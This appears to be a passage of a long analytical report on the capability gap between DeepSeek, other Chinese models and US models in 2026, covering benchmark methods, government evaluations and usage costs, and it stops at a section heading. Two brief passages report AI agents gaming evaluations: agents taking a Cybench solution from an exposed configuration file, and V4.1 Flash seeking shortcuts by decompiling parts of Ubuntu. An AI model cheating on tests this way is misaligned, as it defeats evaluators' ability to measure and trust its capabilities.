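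CAISI changed its benchmark suite soon after testing V4 Pro. Its GLM-5.2 report, which NIST released on 17 July 2026, has no abstract-reasoning area in its table. According to the appendix, CAISI fitted the overall scores to 15 benchmarks, one fewer than in May. The nine tests in the table and six older ones named in the appendix account for all 15, so CAISI has evidently dropped ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning test, from the aggregate. It also added a hacking test, ExploitBench, in which models try to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine using 41 recent vulnerabilities.

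The July appendix does not give the weights. If CAISI still weights areas equally, each of the remaining four now counts for a quarter.

The new suite probably makes Chinese models look closer to US models. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5, V4 Pro's match. But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests that both models took. The exception was CTF-Archive-Diamond, at 39% to 32%. An improvement this small would not normally move the match by four months, so part of the shift probably comes from the change of tests. V4 Pro might well match a newer US model than GPT-5 on the July suite, but the report gives no revised lag for it.

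### Public and held-out tests

A public benchmark's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. This contamination raises the model's score without making the model more capable. If contamination affects DeepSeek's models more than American ones, public benchmarks will understate the lag.

*How far behind are open models* finds that open models were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Contamination would explain the difference, but so would developers training their models on the kinds of task that public benchmarks contain, without seeing the answers.

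Private tests have their own biases, which can make the lag look longer. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the semi-private ARC-AGI questions, but to test a closed US model, it has to send them to the developer's own service. Open models can run on someone else's servers, so any leak would be more likely to help the US developers. CAISI's tests have the same asymmetry, since it runs DeepSeek's models on its own servers and queries the US models through cloud services.

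V4 Pro's software results are consistent with contamination. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times V4 Pro's on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 4.5 times on the held-out PortBench. However, the two tests also differ in difficulty and type of work. PortBench is also noisy, with a standard error of more than five points on V4 Pro's score of 44%.

The widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5's odds were more than five times V4 Pro's. CAISI called CTF-Archive a public benchmark in its July report, and the two held-out tests it named are PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. Some accounts of the evaluation wrongly describe CTF-Archive-Diamond as one of the two non-public tests, including a Hacker News comment by ollin that listed it with PortBench as a private CAISI benchmark. Because V4 Pro's weakest result relative to GPT-5.5 came on a public test, contamination of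 public tests can't be the whole explanation for its uneven scores.

Models can also find answers during a test, for example by searching the web. CAISI treats this as a separate problem because it can happen even with a benchmark published after the model finished training. In one case, agents found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left accessible. US models did most of the successful cheating that CAISI found in its older logs, which would make DeepSeek's lag look slightly longer than it was.

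### Agent software, token budgets, prompts and hosting

On long tasks, the software that connects a model to its tools can change the model's score by more than the gap between two models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching this software changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Weaker models tend to be more sensitive to the choice of software, so a poor choice will usually lengthen the measured lag.

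CAISI tests every model with the same basic agent, which keeps the comparison consistent but may not show each model's best performance. Developers increasingly train models to work with particular products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Epoch considers a shared agent good enough for comparing models, but recommends using the leading products to measure how capable frontier models are.

A tight token budget has a similar effect if DeepSeek's models need more tokens than American ones to solve the same task, as DeepSeek said of V3.2. UK AISI found that V4 Pro still matched Opus 4.5 at a much larger budget, which suggests that the smaller budget had not put it at a disadvantage. CAISI used lower caps and has not published results at other budgets.

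For each benchmark, Epoch AI's index uses a model's highest score across reasoning settings and hosting companies. This keeps one bad host from lowering an open model's score, but it also favours models that evaluators have tested many times, since the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. The results that Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally come from tests that didn't run every model with the same agent software, which can make the measured lag larger or smaller.

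Prompts matter less on simple exams. When Epoch tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss on GPQA, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions. But prompt wording can still matter on other tests. In CAISI's July evaluation, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from its developer. That is a large drop near the top of the scale, where a fall from 96% to 90% cuts the odds of success from 24:1 to 9:1.

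Hosting faults mostly affect open models, because many companies run them and some do it badly. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned nothing or rejected requests when busy. New models were affected most, and people most want to know the lag when a model launches. These faults lower an open model's score and so lengthen its measured lag. They should not have affected CAISI's result for V4 Pro much, since CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score.

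Developers know how to get the best from their own models better than outside evaluators do, even when the evaluators host the models carefully. That probably made AISI's results for V4 Pro slightly too low, and the same is likely true of most outside tests of DeepSeek.

Safety filters also affect the measured lag. In July, CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but ordinary customers get versions that block some hacking requests. The lag in publicly available hacking ability is therefore shorter than the lag CAISI measured.

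### Was CAISI's suite unfair to V4 Pro?

Brand and Lambert (2026) made the main technical criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They attribute the large gap in CAISI's overall scores to three benchmarks and object to how CAISI handled each. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, estimated the result for the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of tasks, and used PortBench, a private software test that nobody else can run.

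The rough influence calculation above supports their point about the importance of the three tests. Their objection to the ARC-AGI-2 scoring is weaker, because CAISI's rule lowered the US models' scores too. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models*, GPT-5.5 scored 79% in CAISI's test against 85% officially, and Opus 4.6 scored 63% against about 69%. The comparison includes no official score for V4 Pro, but nothing suggests that the rule lowered its score more than theirs.

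The hacking score is more doubtful. CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges, which works only if V4 Pro's strengths on the sampled tasks resemble its strengths on the others. CAISI doesn't say how many tasks it ran and gives no margin of error for the 32%, although its July table gives standard errors of about three points for the other models. The estimate could be too high or too low, but it would have to be 14 points too low for V4 Pro to have matched Opus 4.6.

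Brand and Lambert also think that CAISI's simple agent understates what models can do. They point out that the results make rewriting a program in another language look out of reach for AI, even though Bun, a large software project, had just moved from Zig to Rust in a change of about a million lines. They want evaluators to use the software and prompts that work best with each model. This would raise V4 Pro's scores, but probably the American models' too, so it isn't clear how much the lag would shrink.

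As an alternative to CAISI's figure, Brand and Lambert cite Epoch's index, on which the gap between open and closed models has stayed between three and seven months since R1. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does.

ollin gives two readings of the evaluation. On the charitable one, DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks and the model was less capable on unfamiliar tasks. On the uncharitable one, the US government had found that US models do best on tests that only the US government can run. ollin would not be surprised if a Chinese evaluator reached the opposite conclusion.

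CAISI says in the evaluation that it committed to its overall suite in advance. This answers the most serious charge, that CAISI picked tests after seeing V4 Pro fail them, but the suite could still have favored US models from the start. The commitment also doesn't make the results reproducible. Outsiders can't run PortBench, and the May evaluation describes only nine of the 16 benchmarks as part of its results. CAISI has promised fuller accounts of PortBench and of its statistical method.

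One of CAISI's charts makes V4 Pro look worse than the full results do. It compares the tests in DeepSeek's report with tests from CAISI's own suite, but the tests from CAISI's suite are only those on which V4 Pro was behind. The overall score uses the whole suite, so this selection doesn't affect the eight-month estimate.

Some of the results don't fit well with the charge of favouritism. OpenAI developed both FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, yet V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the first and came within five points of it on the second. Seven of the nine tests and V4 Pro's weights are public, so a sceptic with enough hardware could check most of the table. UK AISI also found in its own tests that V4 Pro was at least seven months behind on its simulated network. Eight months therefore seems reasonable for difficult agent work, but too long for science and mathematics.

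### Choosing the US model to compare with

Evaluators can infer different lags from the same scores. DeepSeek took its own results to mean a lag of three to six months, while CAISI read them as parity with US models about two months old. According to CFR, DeepSeek also concedes in its report that V4 is comparable in reasoning and agent work to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which were roughly half a year old.

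When a model's score falls between those of two US models, as GLM-5.2's did, matching it to the better one gives the shorter lag. In scaling01's analysis, Kimi K3 falls between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the trend lines give 6.1 months.

On the Intelligence Index, the same model is only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or 2.9 months by the trend lines. Here the choice of index matters more than the choice of reference model. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it estimates how difficult each benchmark is, while Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand and gives 58% of the total to agent work and short programming problems. scaling01 therefore considers the Intelligence Index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Lambert (2026) argues more broadly in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating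 the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have.

All these figures count from public release. US laboratories often have a model well before they release it, so counting from the day each model was ready would usually lengthen the lag. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected outside organisations did. If the US model that first reached V4 Pro's level was also held back for six weeks, the lag would grow by six weeks minus the time DeepSeek held back V4 Pro. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing at US laboratories could add about a month.

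Including Mythos Preview widens the score gap but does not lengthen V4 Pro's lag. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in CAISI's July table, scored 41%.

### The Stanford AI Index's 1.7% and 2.7%

The smallest published gaps come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) says the gap between US and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best US model ahead by 2.7% on Arena in March 2026. The previous edition's Arena figures for February 2025 give a gap of 1.7%. Both percentages are differences in score, not time.

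Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the difference between two models' scores predicts how often users will vote for one over the other. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, explains that every model starts at 1,000 and that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. The starting value is arbitrary, and changing it would change the percentage gap between two models without changing the models themselves. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score. If Arena had started every model at zero, the scores would be 503 and 464, and the same difference would be 8.4%.

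The 39 points themselves do have a meaning. Ignoring ties, the expected share of votes for the leader is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56,

so users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is a real but modest lead in what people like to read, and developers can tune for it. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

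The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* gives the US and Chinese scores behind the 1.7% gap as 1,385 and 1,362, a difference of 23 points. The 2026 AI Index, using scores that Arena adjusts for the style of the answers, puts the same month's gap at only five points, or 0.4%. The 1.7% figure is also easy to misattribute, because Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) gives 1.70% as the gap between open and closed models that month.

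Some press coverage compared the Arena percentage with a different kind of number. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in the share of benchmark questions that models answered correctly, so comparing them with an Arena percentage can't show how far those gaps have closed. They also date from the end of 2023, not May, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, which includes a smaller gap of 13.5 points on a fourth test.

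The best US score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a gap of 39 points is a lag of about five months, well within the range of the other estimates for China. DeepSeek's best model in March, a month before V4, scored 1,424 and was therefore more than ten months behind.

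## How far behind was V4.1, released in September 2026?

V4.1 Flash came out on 10 September 2026. On routine programming and office tasks, it matched US models that were at most three and a half months old. It was at least three months behind on the hardest agent work and at least seven months behind on one exam of academic knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from DeepSeek's own tests. Two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, had overtaken DeepSeek over the summer.

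### DeepSeek's own results

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4 Pro, but DeepSeek said it outperformed V4 Pro. Since 14 September, the company has sent its customers' V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, and it will do so until V4.1 Pro is ready. V4.1 Flash is therefore the model to use in judging how far behind DeepSeek was that autumn, although a larger V4.1 would probably be closer to the frontier.

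DeepSeek compared it with Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and several Chinese models. These are some of the launch results, in per cent:

| Test | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | V4.1 Flash | V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89.1 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 43.3 | 34.4 | 30.0 | 11.8 | 28.3 | 17.7 |
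| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 31.2 | 12.4 | 37.9 | 12.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 62.7 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 37.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 15.5 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| AutomationBench (general agent work) | 50.3 | 45.8 | 54.8 | 43.2 | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| CyberGym (hacking) | – | 84.5 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | 22.1 | 33.7 | 15.3 | 5.4 | 15.0 | – |
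| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 56.3 | 44.5 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

(On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 cover only the questions without images. V4.1 Flash scored 39.1% on those.)

DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash can match closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks, but this overstates its results. Across the whole table, it beat Opus 5 on five of the 15 tests with scores for both models, and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of 16.

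The three versions of Terminal-Bench show how much the result depends on difficulty. On version 2.1, all six models scored between 88% and 91%. On version 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, Opus 5's odds of success were 2.4 times V4.1 Flash's. Version 4.0 dates from August 2026, so developers had little time to train for it.

The tie with Opus 5 on DeepSWE depends on the agent software. V4.1 Flash scored 74.2% with mini-SWE, the program required by the benchmark's official set-up, but between 65.5% and 72.6% with seven others. The CyberGym lead also calls for some caution, because DeepSeek caught V4.1 Flash looking for shortcuts in its agent tests even though it had restricted internet access. For example, the model decompiled parts of the Ubuntu operating system to find the vulnerabilities.

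On 17 October, five weeks after launch, DeepSeek replaced the weights with an improved set. It reported that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2% to 42.3%, above GPT-5.6 Sol's launch-table score but below Opus 5's. That is a large gain for a minor update, and some of it may come from training on that kind of task.

### Converting the scores to months

Opus 5 succeeded Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May, so Opus 5 was less than three and a half months old when V4.1 Flash came out. On tests where V4.1 Flash matched Opus 5, the lag was therefore no longer than that, assuming older US models did worse than Opus 5.

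But Opus 5 was probably not the best US model. DeepSeek's table leaves out Anthropic's Fable 5, available since 9 June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek concedes in the report's conclusion that V4.1 Flash comes close to both in everyday use but trails them on the most challenging tasks. On those tasks, V4.1 Flash was at least three months behind, because Fable 5 had already been available for that long.

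The longest lag is on Humanity's Last Exam, for which DeepSeek's April report on V4 includes scores for older US models. V4.1 Flash scored 36.8%, below the 40.0% for Opus 4.6, which came out in early February. That put V4.1 Flash at least seven months behind. The October update scored 42.6%, above Opus 4.6 but below the 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was nearly eight months old by then.

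This test probably shows V4.1 Flash at its worst, because smaller models tend to store fewer facts. V4 Pro, the larger model it replaced, did better. When DeepSeek gave V4.1 Flash tools on the same exam, the model scored 63.9%, against 63.6% for Opus 5. The shortfall is therefore mostly in stored facts, which matters less to a customer whose agent can search for information.

Nobody outside the company had checked these results at launch, as The Next Web noted in *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. CAISI and UK AISI published assessments of Chinese models that summer, before V4.1 Flash came out.

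### The 3% gap on LiveBench

One outside comparison uses LiveBench, a public benchmark that averages scores in areas such as reasoning, mathematics, programming, data analysis and language. A program can check the answers, and its makers regularly add new questions to reduce the chance that models have seen them in training.

In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence compared the best Chinese and US models on LiveBench. He found that the gap had shrunk to 3%, from about 9% in May and 15% early in the year, according to *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an account of his analysis by the Chinese news site 观察者网. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for the leading Anthropic model, and ranked sixth, the highest place for any Chinese model since R1. Lea considered DeepSeek's performance comparable to that of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI systems, but warned that such rankings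 change.

The 3% is the 2.3-point difference divided by the score. Unlike the Stanford AI Index's 2.7% on Arena, it has a clear meaning because a LiveBench score of zero means no correct answers, but it is still a gap in scores.

Five models ranked above V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on LiveBench. The lag is the time between the release of the first US model to beat that score and the release of V4.1 Flash. 观察者网 doesn't give the five models' names or release dates, so we can't tell from the LiveBench ranking whether DeepSeek was one month behind or five. If Fable 5 was one of the five, the lag was at least three months.

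The fall from 15% to 3% probably overstates how much Chinese developers caught up, because gaps shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose the best US model had scored 70 early in the year and the best Chinese model 15% less, or 59.5. The US model's odds of success would then have been about 1.6 times the Chinese model's. With the same odds ratio and a US score of 83.4, the Chinese model would score about 76, a gap of 9%. In this example, about half of the narrowing occurs only because scores are closer to 100%. The rest would be real, since V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 rather than 76.

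### What government testers found for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Its lag was shorter in hacking, where it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was just over four months old.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of a few weeks. But on CAISI's PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 looks better on the Intelligence Index than in CAISI's tests, but not as good as Z.ai claimed. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a June analysis by yaroslavvb, matches it to GPT-5.4 on that index, for a lag of 3.4 months.

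Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, did very well on public leaderboards. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, counts it among the few open models that have caught up with closed ones. But the two governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts its hacking ability significantly below that of the leading US models.

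One of their tests was ExploitBench, which involves attacking known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 had scored 38% and GPT-5.5 41%. GPT-5.5 came out 12 weeks before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was at least 12 weeks behind on this test. The comparison is slightly imprecise, because the same model, GLM-5.2, scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21% in CAISI's July report.

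The percentages understate the practical difference. ExploitBench awards points for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running the attacker's own code on the target. A model can therefore earn a fair share of the points without producing a usable attack. Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on an average of 20.

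The other test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack on which V4 Pro had got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two finished it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

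UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 before releasing the weights, and their overall hacking score for the model is based on ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's July tests, the US models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off.

DeepSeek's own results for V4.1 Flash on hacking benchmarks are just as uneven. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but got less than half of Sol's score on ExploitGym. If CAISI tested V4.1 Flash on ExploitBench, the model would be unlikely to score near the top US models.

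### Raschka's count in December

The most recent measurement is by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over several years, unlike the Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

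By this count, R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview, the US model it is matched to, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading US model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

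Raschka gives no separate lag for V4.1 Flash. But if Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models in the ranking, V4.1 Flash scored no higher than 337, and DeepSeek was at least 93 days behind on 3 December, possibly much more.

The 64-day figure is on the short side because the rule always counts from the better of the two closed models on either side of a score. Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored at least 323 but less than 337. Counting from Fable 5 would put Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days behind at release, or almost five months. Counting to the publication of the weights, rather than to the first release, would also lengthen the lag. For Kimi K3, it would add up to 11 days to a lag of about three months, because Moonshot offered the model to users on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

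The leading US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December. Chinese developers were therefore about three months ahead of American ones in open models, though they also trailed the closed frontier.

A trend-line estimate from September gives a similar lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits lines to METR's time horizons and finds open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also finds that the open models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months and the closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with each doubling and disappear in less than a year. That forecast deserves scepticism, because a line through R1's launch scores in January 2025 would also have predicted that China would soon catch up, and the lag grew instead.

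### DeepSeek's lag and China's

The other Chinese developers' models were these far behind:

| Model | Measurement | Nearest US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3½ |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Progress Index | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | ExploitBench | Below GPT-5.5 | at least 3 |
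| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Progress Index | Fable 5.1 | 2 |

(The match between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index follows from the dates, if Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned.)

The difference between China's lag and DeepSeek's was largest in early summer. China was six months behind by CAISI's match on the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's best model was still the preview of V4 Pro, which CAISI had matched to GPT-5, a model released more than ten months earlier. Part of the four-month difference comes from CAISI changing its tests between the two evaluations.

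V4.1 Flash put DeepSeek back at or near the top in China. In DeepSeek's table, it beat Kimi K3 on every agent and programming test with scores for both models, and LiveBench ranked it first among Chinese models. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 37.9% to 31.2%, until DeepSeek's October update. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on the Progress Index.

China's average lag would be shorter than DeepSeek's even if every Chinese model came out equally far behind, because several Chinese companies release models at different times. From late April to early November, a new contender for the Chinese lead appeared about every 50 days: Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag grows between releases, and these gaps added an average of 25 days to China's. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash 139 days after the V4 preview, which added an average of 70 days to its own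 lag. That makes DeepSeek's average lag about a month and a half longer than China's, or slightly less if the finished V4 Pro of August counts as a new model. It probably should, because V4 Pro's score on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 38.3% in DeepSeek's April report to 65.3% in its September report.

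## Does DeepSeek look closer when cost is counted?

The lags described so far do not account for what the models cost to use. DeepSeek usually charges far less per token than the leading US developers, and a customer may prefer a model that is eight months behind if it costs a tenth as much. Counting cost makes DeepSeek look closer, but how much closer depends on which US model it is compared with. DeepSeek has often been over 90% cheaper than the most capable US models. Small US models of similar ability compete more closely on cost. One was cheaper than V3.1 in 2025, and another cost more than V4 Pro on most, but not all, of CAISI's benchmarks in 2026.

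Cost can mean three things. The price per token is the developer's listed rate. The end-to-end cost is what a customer pays to complete a task, so it also depends on how many tokens the model uses. The training cost is what the developer spent to build the model.

### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the model's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. DeepSeek says the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it covers only chip rental, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048-chip cluster.

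The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training cost and predicts about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3. Its dollar estimate is $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing than DeepSeek did.

V3's computing cost was also low compared with similar figures for other models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, quotes Stanford's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B. Those are outside estimates, while DeepSeek reported the V3 figure itself.

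In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models, and that this let it understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports the allegation and the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it was groundless. Even if the agencies are right, the count of chip-hours could still be accurate, though it would leave out the value of other companies' work. Either way, customers aren't billed separately for training.

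### How CAISI compares costs

A low token price can exaggerate how much a model saves, because some models write many more tokens than others to reach the same answer. For example, at its release Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for output ($15 per million tokens against $30) and 40% less for input. But Taboga reports that running Artificial Analysis's whole Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of only 29%. Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens on the index, roughly twice the median for other models.

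CAISI therefore compares what two models cost to run on the same tasks. To find a US model comparable to V4 Pro, it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. For each benchmark, it then compared the two models' average cost per task at the developers' listed prices, counting only the tasks that both had solved.

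CAISI has published two such comparisons of DeepSeek's models:

- **September 2025:** GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 across 13 benchmarks, as NIST and Axios reported, so V3.1 cost about 54% more.
- **May 2026:** V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The 2025 evaluation's cost finding is about whole tasks, and a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task if it uses more of them. Hartford, who attacked the evaluation as political, wrongly took the finding to mean that DeepSeek charged more per token.

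Comparing cost only on tasks that both models solve keeps the work the same, but it ignores the cost of failed attempts, which can be high because a stuck agent may keep going until its budget runs out. On the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each solved 32% of the tasks, so the cost comparison covers at most that share.

The seven benchmarks also include little agent work. Five are sets of science or mathematics problems, and only two, SWE-bench Verified and CTF-Archive-Diamond, involve long tasks. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of the failed GPT-5.4 mini run.

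### Why long tasks favour DeepSeek

At each step of a task, an agent sends the model everything that has happened so far, plus whatever is new. The provider can cache its processing of the old part, and it charges much less for those tokens.

Suppose an agent starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes in another 35,000 as it works. If those arrive over 13 further steps, the model rereads about 400,000 tokens from the cache. Over 50 steps, it rereads about 1.6 million, although the amount of new text is the same.

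These are the prices per million tokens that CAISI used:

| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

With 50,000 uncached input tokens, 400,000 cached ones and 20,000 output tokens, the costs are:

V4 Pro: 0.05 × 1.74 + 0.4 × 0.0145 + 0.02 × 3.48 ≈ $0.162

GPT-5.4 mini: 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.02 × 4.50 ≈ $0.158

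V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are nearly equal in cost. With 1.6 million cached tokens, V4 Pro's cost rises to $0.180, while GPT-5.4 mini's rises to $0.248. V4 Pro becomes cheaper at about 480,000 cached tokens because DeepSeek's cached price was 1/120 of its uncached price, while OpenAI's was 1/10.

This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. On the longer task, V4 Pro could use up to 38% more tokens of every kind before it lost its advantage.

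On exam questions, nearly all the cost comes from output tokens because the prompts are short. V4 Pro's output price was 23% lower than GPT-5.4 mini's, so it would have to write about 1.8 times as many tokens to end up 41% more expensive on such a test.

### The prices DeepSeek actually charged

CAISI used list prices, but DeepSeek was soon offering V4 Pro at a 75% discount. *Öffentliche LLM-API-Preise*, a price tracker, recorded the promotional discount on 7 May 2026, six days after CAISI published its evaluation. DeepSeek made it permanent on 22 May, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026).

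The discount applied equally to all three prices, so dividing V4 Pro's costs by four corrects CAISI's result. With that correction, V4 Pro is between 65% and 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks. CAISI's figures therefore understated V4 Pro's cost advantage within a week of publication.

The low prices did not last either. In late June, DeepSeek announced surcharges for busy times. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, gives a planned peak price for V4 Pro of $1.77 per million output tokens, but the peak price was $3.96 when the new prices took effect in mid-August with the finished version of the model. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*, calculates that V4 Pro's prices rose to between 1.5 and 12 times their previous level. The peak price of cached input rose the most, which raises the cost of the long agent tasks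 on which DeepSeek had its biggest advantage. One developer told Liu that DeepSeek now cost as much as comparable models.

V4.1 Flash brought prices down again in September. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives its prices alongside those of US models. The cached prices for V4 Pro after August come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Here is what the two example tasks cost at each set of prices:

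| Model and prices | 400,000 cached tokens | 1.6 million cached tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.158 | $0.248 |
| V4 Pro, list price in April | $0.162 | $0.180 |
| V4 Pro, discounted, May to August | $0.041 | $0.045 |
| V4 Pro, from mid-August, peak | $0.163 | $0.216 |
| V4 Pro, from mid-August, off-peak | $0.081 | $0.108 |
| V4.1 Flash, September, peak | $0.041 | $0.049 |
| V4.1 Flash, September, off-peak | $0.021 | $0.024 |
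| Claude Opus 5, September | $0.950 | $1.550 |

The off-peak price is the relevant one for most American customers. Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 hours a week. In New York those hours fall in the evening and at night, but the afternoon peak covers much of the European morning.

### How much the choice of US model matters

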